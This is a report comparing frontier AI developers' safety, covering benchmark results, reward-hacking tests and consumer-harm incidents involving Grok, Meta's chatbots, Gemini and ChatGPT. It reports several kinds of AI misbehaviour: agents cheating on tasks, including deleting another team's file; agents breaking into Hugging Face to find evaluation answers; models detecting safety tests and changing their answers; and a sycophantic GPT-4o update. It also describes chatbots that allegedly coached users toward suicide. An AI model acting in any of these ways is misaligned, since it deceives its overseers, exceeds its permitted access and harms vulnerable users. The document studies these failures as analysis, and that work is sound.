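xAI's failure to return the survey was its first since the index's first edition. The institute sent the questions on 20 April 2026, less than three months after SpaceX acquired xAI. That timing fits the idea that joining a larger group made xAI less open. But SpaceX was also preparing its stock market listing that spring, when companies tend to limit what they say in public, and xAI's disclosures had been thin long before the merger.

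## How the companies' models behave in outside tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave better than Google's and xAI's in most outside tests, and the scorecards broadly agree. The tests and scorecards don't agree about the companies below the top two, though, and two Google models can differ by more than the integrated developers differ from the independent ones. Outsiders have to supply most of this evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as fairness and safety.

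### How a test scores refusals

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that is meant to reward models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The benchmarking firm gives each model harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. It then combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. A model that refused everything would be useless, and although it would score perfectly on the first measure, it would score zero on the second.

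The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four already existed (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, built FORTRESS to measure whether safeguards prevent dangerous answers and whether they block useful ones. Meta created CyberSecEval, so two of the five evaluations have ties to a frontier developer. These ties don't make the questions unfair, but a developer that helped write a test knows better than its rivals which answers score well.

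Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with mass-casualty weapons and child abuse. It left out bias, manipulation and flattery, where the right answer is more often a matter of judgement. The index therefore tests whether a model avoids the worst behaviour, and a model with a high score may still have many lesser faults.

### Four benchmarks from spring 2026

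The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results, collected in May 2026, from four older benchmarks. HELM Safety combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers six qualities, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The fourth is a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, with six tests of traits such as honesty under pressure. The table's last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), which covers the companies' previous models.

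| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested in May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark | Grok 4.3 |
| HELM Safety (maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | Not available | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | Not available | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (maximum 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | Not available | 0.57 |
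| CAIS dashboard (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | Not available | 47.1 |
| AIR-Bench, November 2025 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The two independent developers take the top two places on all four benchmarks. With four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six on any single benchmark. The odds for the four benchmarks can't be multiplied together, because the results all describe the same four models. The pattern also barely holds on TrustLLM, where OpenAI leads Google and xAI by only 0.01.

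Below the top two companies, the benchmark results do not match the scorecard grades. Google DeepMind is far ahead of xAI in the institute's overall grades, but the two tie on three benchmarks and xAI does better on the fourth. The reviewers still gave Google a C and xAI an F for current harms, so they must have based most of that difference on other evidence in the domain, such as incidents involving real users. Meta received its D- in the same domain without any benchmark results for its flagship model.

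Two of Google's numbers are doubtful. Its HELM Safety average leaves out a score of 0.00 on a multiple-choice test of social bias. Guessing alone would get some answers right, so the zero probably reflects a fault in how the test processed Gemini's answers. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the other companies' averages include the bias test. On the remaining four tests, Grok 4.3 averages about 0.94 and Gemini 0.87, which puts xAI ahead of Google instead of tied with it. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 must also be inconsistent with the four category scores behind it, because they are all higher, ranging from 0.81 to 0.85. If the category scores are right, Google's average should be about 0.83, only 0.03 below Anthropic's.

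xAI's lead over Google on the CAIS dashboard comes almost entirely from one test, which measures how often a model answers hazardous expert questions about viruses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, which means it refused almost none of them. GPT-5.5 scored 84.0, Grok 4.3 43.9 and Claude Opus 4.7 42.3. Without this test, the averages are 33.3 for Anthropic, 33.9 for OpenAI, 47.7 for xAI and 49.3 for Google. That is the clearest division between the two groups in any of the benchmark results. Dan Hendrycks, one of the dashboard's four listed creators, has also advised xAI on safety, although xAI's scores vary too much to suggest favouritism. Grok has the best result of the four on harmful behaviour in text adventure games and the worst on resistance to attacks against AI agents.

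The division does not hold beyond the five companies. The institute also has benchmark results for Alibaba, which is integrated, and for the independent developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. With these included, the three integrated companies average 0.91 on HELM Safety and the five independent ones 0.84. The integrated companies are also slightly ahead on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM, and slightly behind on the CAIS dashboard.

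### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Companies now use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that refuses dangerous requests can still do harm while pursuing a legitimate goal. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

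Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

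This is the strongest evidence in favour of the independent developers. The differences are far larger than on the older benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The scenarios involve everyday work, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. According to InternetUA, research that Anthropic published in August supports this argument, finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

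### Tests with teenage users

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, has assessed chatbots from all five developers. In 2025 it rated the risk as "minimal" for Claude, "moderate" for ChatGPT, "high" for Gemini and "unacceptable" for Meta AI. In January 2026 it described Grok as among the worst chatbots it had assessed. The Future of Life Institute's ranking has the same order. However, Anthropic offers Claude only to adults, which qualifies its rating.

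The differences disappeared in a more demanding test. In an assessment published in November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The chatbots often responded well to a single, explicit mention of suicide or self-harm, but they missed signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis, and their responses got worse as conversations grew longer. Most of the benchmarks above would not detect this decline, because they score short exchanges.

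### Differences between models from one company

In Gray Swan's results, the spread among Google's own models is about twice the gap between the integrated and independent developers. Based on each company's best result, the independent developers average 2.5% (OpenAI's 0.8% and Anthropic's 4.1%) and the integrated ones 29.5% (Google's 8.0% and xAI's 50.9%), a gap of 27 points. Google's models span 55 points, from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

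Part of that spread is due to the type of model, since Google uses the name Flash for faster, cheaper models, and this one is from an earlier generation. Neon and Hydrogen are a fairer comparison because both are Gemini 4 models. They differ by 10.6 points, which is less than the gap between the groups but more than the 3.9 points between Neon and Anthropic's two models. Which Google model a customer chooses can therefore matter more than whether they choose Google or Anthropic.

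EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* shows a similar overlap on different subjects, including historical revisionism and support for human rights. On its scale of 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT models score from 71 to 76, Google's Gemini models from 67 to 73 and xAI's Grok models from 60 to 71. The 11-point gap between the best and worst Grok models is larger than the 5-point gap between the best Grok and best GPT models.

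OpenAI's and Anthropic's models vary less. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% with GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. In both cases, the two OpenAI models' rates were much closer to each other than to the Google model's. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* similarly reports that only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 out of 100 throughout its tests of resistance to jailbreaks.

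Google's models differ from one another more than integrated developers differ from independent ones. The same is true of xAI's models on some measures, but not of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Owning chips and data centres does not explain why one Google model cheats eight times as often as another. A more likely explanation is that the two independent developers apply their safety training more evenly across the models they sell, though outside tests cannot confirm this.

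Scores also change quickly from one release to the next. On AIR-Bench, xAI rose from 0.40 with Grok 4 to 0.77 with Grok 4.3. Among the four companies with results on both dates, the independent developers' lead fell from about 0.35 to about 0.13 in seven months, almost entirely because of xAI's improvement. SpaceX acquired xAI during that period, but the acquisition probably does not explain the improvement, since Z.ai rose from 0.55 to 0.94 and DeepSeek from 0.48 to 0.78 without changing owners.

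Google's position on the CAIS dashboard has been more stable. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led most capability tests when it came out in late 2025 but trailed other frontier models on safety, where Claude Opus 4.5 came first. Of the four companies with results in May 2026, Anthropic was again first, with Claude Opus 4.7, and Google was last, with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why a good score is only a floor

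The Future of Life Institute describes benchmark performance as a minimum standard, not a complete measure of safety. In its results, Alibaba had the highest HELM Safety score of any company and Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score, yet both received an F for risk assessment and neither had published a safety framework. A model can refuse standard harmful requests even if its developer has never checked whether it could help make a weapon.

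*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), which also covered Grok 4.1 Fast, found that models with strong results on standard benchmarks did worse under tougher testing. Some benchmarks have become too easy to separate the leading models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks one of HELM Safety's five tests as saturated, meaning that top models score close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.94 on that test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.75, so the test can still identify weaker results.

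Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use if the model can tell the two apart. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report in The Decoder listed in *AI safety* by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. The most capable models are probably the best at this, so tests could overstate the safety of the leading companies' models the most. OpenAI has the lowest reward-hacking rate in Gray Swan's test, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

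Companies often run separate software, called filters, around a model to block or redirect certain requests, which also makes outside test results harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 redirected about 8% of the tasks in one general test of ability to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one that accepted the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Tests may also reach a model without all of its protections. This could explain GPT-5.5's poor result on the CAIS virology questions, since OpenAI released the model with extra biological safeguards.

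For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services and open models without any filters. Neither method covers every way of buying a model. Anthropic, for example, earns nearly half of its revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, where Claude may run with different filters from those on Anthropic's own service.

All of these results also become outdated quickly. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 edition on 8 November, and Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released newer models by the time it was published.

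## Safety lapses at Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have all faced serious complaints that their consumer products harmed people. In the best-documented cases, the harm often spread through a social network or search engine that the same company controlled, while owning chips and data centres played little visible part. Several cases trace back to a choice by senior staff.

The evidence is much stronger for some cases than for others. xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok, and Meta confirmed that its permissive chatbot rules were genuine. A Canadian regulator has made findings against xAI, and a New Mexico jury has found against Meta. The claims that Google's Gemini contributed to a death and to a child's suicidal crisis are still allegations.

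### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok's account on X, @Grok, replies publicly when a user tags it. On 8 July 2025, the account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames.

xAI apologised on 12 July and published a timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had changed the code that supplies @Grok's instructions. The new instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok answered in kind. Staff noticed the next morning and switched off the account's replies at about 3.13 p.m., 16 hours after the change. xAI then deleted the instructions and said that the underlying model had not caused the problem. Musk's explanation was that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

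xAI has not said who approved the new instructions, but they fit what Musk had been asking for in public. In June he had complained that Grok was repeating the views of "legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly.

xAI also already knew that changing Grok's instructions could go badly wrong. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised edit. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, review every change to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Two months later, it either failed to review the new instructions or reviewed and approved them.

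The official response was limited. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, without a model card.

A few lines of instructions caused this failure, and a company on rented servers could have written the same lines, so owning data centres had nothing to do with it. Owning X did matter, because Grok took its tone from X users' posts and published its replies to a mass audience before anyone had checked them. In a private app, the same instructions would have produced offensive answers that few people saw.

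### Sexualised images of real people

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives the fullest official account of Grok's next major failure in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses, and X Corp. runs X.

@Grok had been able to generate images since March 2025 and to edit them since about April. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, large numbers of users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexualised poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

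X Corp. and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December and began removing images that day. But xAI took 11 days, until 8 January, to block such requests to @Grok, and 17 days, until 14 January, to extend the block to the other versions of Grok. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), Musk first responded by laughing at some of the images. He also praised the growth in X's user numbers during the same period.

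Both companies had assessed the privacy risks beforehand, but poorly. xAI considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation and rated the periodic creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. It did not consider that many users might do this at once. It also never assessed @Grok separately, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach existing services. The commissioner disagreed because @Grok's images are public by default. X Corp. had assessed only an older image model. It did not update that assessment until March 2026, when it cited the incident as evidence that its response protocol worked.

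X's reports to European regulators have the same gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

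Governments reacted faster than they had in July. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced new restrictions (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened a case on 26 January about X's duties to assess and reduce risks (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing in Paris in April. Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided on 3 December 2026.

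Canada's commissioner found in June that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. He recommended that they suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They disputed the findings and refused to suspend the tool, but accepted his other four recommendations, including an annual outside audit. The commissioner has no power to fine companies or order changes, and he asked for both powers when he announced the findings.

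xAI has placed most of the blame on users. It told the commissioner that they bear primary responsibility for what they generate, and in July it sued one of them, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Its own fixes were incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relays a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. SpaceX's prospectus put the legal risk connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to the same article.

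In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX. They allege that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak to attract users, and Virginia claims that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". If the states prove this, the main cause was a commercial decision. The Canadian findings do not establish whether it was, since they are based on poor risk assessment and a slow response.

This case makes it unusually easy to separate the effects of owning infrastructure from those of owning a social network. People could use the same image model through @Grok, a private chatbot inside X, or Grok's own website and app. All of these had the same owner, but the commissioner found that the concerns arose mainly on X through @Grok. X gave users a huge number of photographs of real people, a button beside each one, and an audience for the resulting images.

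The comparison is limited because images made on the website stay private unless the user shares a link. Reporters who obtained such images found some far more graphic than those on X. The evidence therefore shows that X made the public harm much worse, but not that people misused the website less often.

Being part of a group of companies also contributed. X Corp. and xAI had been sister companies since March 2025, and xAI ran the @Grok account on X Corp.'s platform. Each company assessed its own part of the service, but neither examined what the combination could do. A single company could have made the same mistake, but the split made it easier for each to treat the risk as already covered.

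### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could say. The document classed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable, though it prohibited some more explicit language about children under 13. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

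Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and it deleted them after Reuters asked about them. This explanation is hard to accept in full because several departments had approved the rules.

Meta had also received earlier warnings. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but restricted what those accounts could do. Internal messages made public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company show that child-safety staff had raised concerns about romantic chatbots in early 2024. The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected stricter limits and parental controls. Meta replied that the state had quoted selectively and that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep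 explicit chatbots away from younger users.

Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report, and 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies about children's safety later that month. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The seven included Meta, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and xAI.

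Meta's social networks matter in this case because they put the chatbots in apps that teenagers already used every day. They also shape what the company wants from a chatbot, because an advertising business earns more when people spend longer in its apps, and a chatbot that flirts may keep them there. Meta's data centres are irrelevant, since staff could have written the same rules for a chatbot on rented servers.

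This motive is plausible, but Meta's documents do not establish it, and a company without a social network could have it too. Character.AI, a start-up that owned neither a social network nor data centres, faced similar complaints about sexualised conversations with minors.

### The New Mexico verdict

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The trial had lasted almost seven weeks. Jurors reached their decision in one day, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

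The verdict is one of the strongest findings against any of the five developers, but it has little to do with frontier AI. New Mexico's attorney general brought the case in 2023, after state agents created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl on Meta's apps. According to Quartz, the state's complaint was about predators on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and about Meta's misleading claims of safety. The jury's reported findings concern those platforms. The lawsuit brought the internal messages about chatbots to light, but the penalty was not for what a chatbot told a child.

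New Mexico multiplied 208,000 teenage users a month by $5,000, which gives $1.04 billion for each type of violation, and asked for about $2 billion in total. The jury awarded $375 million, which corresponds to 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. Meta takes in $375 million in about 16 hours, based on the 2025 revenue of $201 billion reported by Fortune (2026). A court order to change the platforms could matter more to Meta than the money, and TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case* (2026) identifies this as the question for the next phase of the case.

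Listing the verdict as an AI incident would make Meta's models look worse on evidence that isn't about them. The verdict is relevant to AI safety in a narrower way, because the jury concluded that Meta hid what it knew about dangers to children, and the company now decides how much to tell the public about its chatbots. Here too, the problem came from running a social network, not from Meta's chips.

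### Lawsuits over Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025 after talking with Gemini for about two months. His father sued Google on 4 March 2026, alleging that his son spoke to a voice version of Gemini as his "AI wife" and came to believe it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). In late September, Gavalas went to the area around Miami's airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. The family says Gemini guided him there and later drafted a suicide note.

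Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It said its models generally handle such conversations well but "are not perfect". These replies do not contradict the family's main claim, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and then return to the delusion. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's human reviewers.

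Gavalas went to Gemini for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, and later subscribed to Google's most expensive plan, according to CBS News. Google's search engine does not seem to have led him to the chatbot. His lawyers say the conversations turned romantic within days, after a series of upgrades to Gemini. If their account is right, the failure lay in how Google designed and monitored the chatbot for long, emotional conversations. Common Sense Media found that chatbots from several companies got worse in such conversations.

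A November 2026 lawsuit centres on Google's control of distribution. The parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the complaint, say she never looked for a chatbot. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, Google's AI appeared when she ran an ordinary search on her school-issued laptop. She began using AI Mode, the Gemini chatbot inside Google Search, heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The family alleges that Gemini told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Her parents intervened in time.

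The lawyers also allege that Google's leaders knew the model behind AI Mode, Gemini 3 Flash, was dangerous and released it to gain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite KORA, a nonprofit research project, which gave the model failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handles young people's mental health. If KORA tested the model only after its release, the results cannot show what executives knew beforehand. Internal emails or test reports could show this, and the family may obtain them if the case proceeds. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California.

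The family itself says other failures contributed. The school used another company's monitoring software, which was set up wrongly and sent its alerts to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, and who then warned the parents. The family also says that Google gives ordinary users complete records of their AI conversations but withholds them for student accounts, so neither the parents nor the school could see what was happening.

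If these allegations are true, Google's integration contributed a great deal, though not through chips. Google supplied the laptop's operating system, the search engine and the chatbot, and schools gave the laptops to children who could not choose another product. An independent developer would have needed a deal with a school or a laptop maker to reach the same child in the same way.

### Google and Character.AI

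Google's involvement with Character.AI is the only case here in which a cloud business had a direct role. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google but left in 2021, after executives declined to release it over safety and fairness concerns. They founded Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. In 2023 the start-up agreed to use Google's cloud services and chips. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and rehired both founders.

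Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Google said it was a separate company that had never designed or managed the app. Garcia argued that Google had supplied technology, staff and computing while aware of the dangers.

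On 21 May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She allowed Garcia to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google, Futurism reports. Such a ruling means only that the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were proved. Google and Character.AI settled this and related lawsuits before trial, in January 2026 (Intelligibberish's *Google Sued After Gemini Allegedly 'Coached' Man Into Fatal Delusion* (2026)). Two months earlier, Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for users under 18.

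The history supports both sides of the argument about integration. In 2021 Google held back a chatbot that it considered unready, as people expect of an established company with a reputation to protect. But the technology still reached the public, because the engineers left and released a similar product, Character.AI, with fewer restraints. Google then sold them computing, which gave it a commercial interest in the app's growth without direct control over its safeguards, and bought back their expertise. But another cloud company could have supplied the same servers, so Google's infrastructure helped the app to grow but does not explain its design.

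No court has found Google liable for a death or self-harm connected with a chatbot. In July 2026, however, a judge ruled that Google must face a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

### Owning infrastructure and owning distribution

The table sets out how each product reached people and whether the company's own chips or cloud services played a part.

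| Case | How it reached people | Part played by own chips or cloud | Main cause, found or alleged | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Public replies on X | None apparent | New instructions for the chatbot | xAI apologised |
| Grok's sexualised images | Mainly public replies on X | None apparent | Launch without an adequate risk assessment | Canadian finding; lawsuits and an EU case pending |
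| Meta's chatbot rules | Chatbots inside Meta's social apps | None apparent | Written policy that several departments approved | Meta confirmed and changed the rules |
| New Mexico verdict | Meta's social apps | None apparent | Harm to children and misleading claims about safety | Jury finding; Meta said it would appeal |
| Death of Jonathan Gavalas | Gemini, by the user's choice | None apparent | Alleged design of the chatbot | Allegation |
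| Emma's crisis | Google Search on a school laptop | None apparent | Alleged rushed release | Allegation |
| Death of Sewell Setzer | Character.AI's app | Google rented computing to the start-up | Alleged design of the app | Settled without a trial |

Google, Meta and xAI each have large data centres and a large audience, so comparing them with Anthropic or OpenAI cannot show whether the data centres or the audience matters. Companies with only one of these are more useful for separating the two. OpenAI rents most of its computing but has an enormous audience for ChatGPT, and O'Brien describes two wrongful-death suits against it that resemble the Gavalas case. Character.AI had no infrastructure of its own. A company can therefore face this kind of harm without owning data centres, as long as many people talk to its chatbot.

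The reverse comparison is harder because none of the five developers owns large data centres without also having a consumer audience. The closest test is Colossus, where SpaceX trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic. Sharing a data centre does not give Claude and Grok the same safeguards or failures. However, Claude does not edit photographs of real people, so the comparison offers little evidence about the image scandal.

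Owning infrastructure could still have an indirect effect by lowering costs. Generating images takes computing power, and a company with its own chips can more easily offer an image tool to a whole social network for free. xAI partly reversed that choice in January 2026, when it restricted @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. But OpenAI also offers free image generation on rented computing, so low costs make a careless launch easier but are not necessary for one.

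Distribution has clearer effects. A search engine or social network can, overnight, put a chatbot in front of people who never asked for one, including children. A feature also becomes harder to withdraw once it is part of a product that millions of people use. xAI's refusal to suspend its image tool in Canada is consistent with this, although the company said its new safeguards made suspension unwarranted.

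Developers that own platforms also face regulators that a chatbot company might avoid. Ofcom and the European Commission could act quickly over Grok because X already had duties under laws for online platforms. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom acknowledged British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. Ofcom would have had a weaker case if the same images had appeared only on Grok's website. Integrated developers may therefore face more official investigations than independent ones for similar conduct.

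### Why counting incidents misleads

Counting each company's incidents would not settle the comparison, because the totals would mostly reflect other factors, such as the number of users. In late 2025 Google reported about 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app, nearly eight times the estimate for Grok. If both chatbots harmed one user in every 100 million each month, they would be equally safe for any given user, but Gemini would have six or seven monthly cases and Grok fewer than one.

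Dividing by the number of users would help, but companies count users differently. OpenAI publishes weekly figures and Google monthly ones, and a person who sees an AI answer in a search result may not count as a chatbot user. Time spent also matters, because someone who exchanges thousands of messages a month with a chatbot, as Emma allegedly did, faces a different risk from someone who asks it for a recipe.

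It is also unclear what counts as an incident. The Grok image scandal could be one incident, two because @Grok and the website failed separately, or 3 million if each image counts. Even the number of images is uncertain, since another estimate for the same 11 days was 1.8 million and Canada's commissioner declined to endorse any figure. Meta's chatbot rules might count as one incident or as none, because a rule is not itself an injury.

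Press attention and litigation also affect what becomes public. @Grok's worst posts were public, so journalists found them within hours or days. Gavalas's conversations were private and came to light five months after his death because his family sued. Families need a lawyer willing to take on a large company, and Edelson, who represents the Gavalas family, also represents two families suing OpenAI. A few law firms' choices can therefore change how the companies rank by number of lawsuits.

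Differences in monitoring distort the numbers in the opposite direction, because a company that searches carefully for problems and publishes the results will look worse than one that monitors its products badly and has fewer incidents to report. X Corp. told Canada's commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but xAI could give no equivalent figure for its standalone app because it had no reliable way to count. X Corp. also said that its fixes had cut violations by about half, but didn't say from what total.

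The Future of Life Institute added an indicator to its July 2026 index that covers major incidents and how each company responded. The indicator includes harms that AI systems "allegedly" caused as well as proven ones, so reviewers must decide how much weight to give an unproven lawsuit.

How a company behaved before and after it learned of a problem is a better basis for comparison than how many problems it had. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts in 16 hours but took 11 days to block the sexualised images on @Grok, a failure that involved a popular new feature. Meta changed its rules about children only after a reporter obtained them, more than three months after the Wall Street Journal had published evidence of the problem. Nobody outside Google can yet calculate how quickly Google responded, because no court has established when its staff first knew about Gavalas's or Emma's conversations.

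## Safety lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI faces the same kind of complaint as Google and Meta, that its chatbot harmed vulnerable users. It also twice failed to contain unreleased models in 2026, during a hacking test in July and during training in September. Anthropic's known failures are mostly leaks and other security problems. Its largest disruption came from a government order whose grounds it disputes.

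OpenAI has admitted the containment failures and one bad product launch. The claims that ChatGPT contributed to users' deaths have not been proven, and OpenAI denies the best-known one.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

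In one stage of training, a model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

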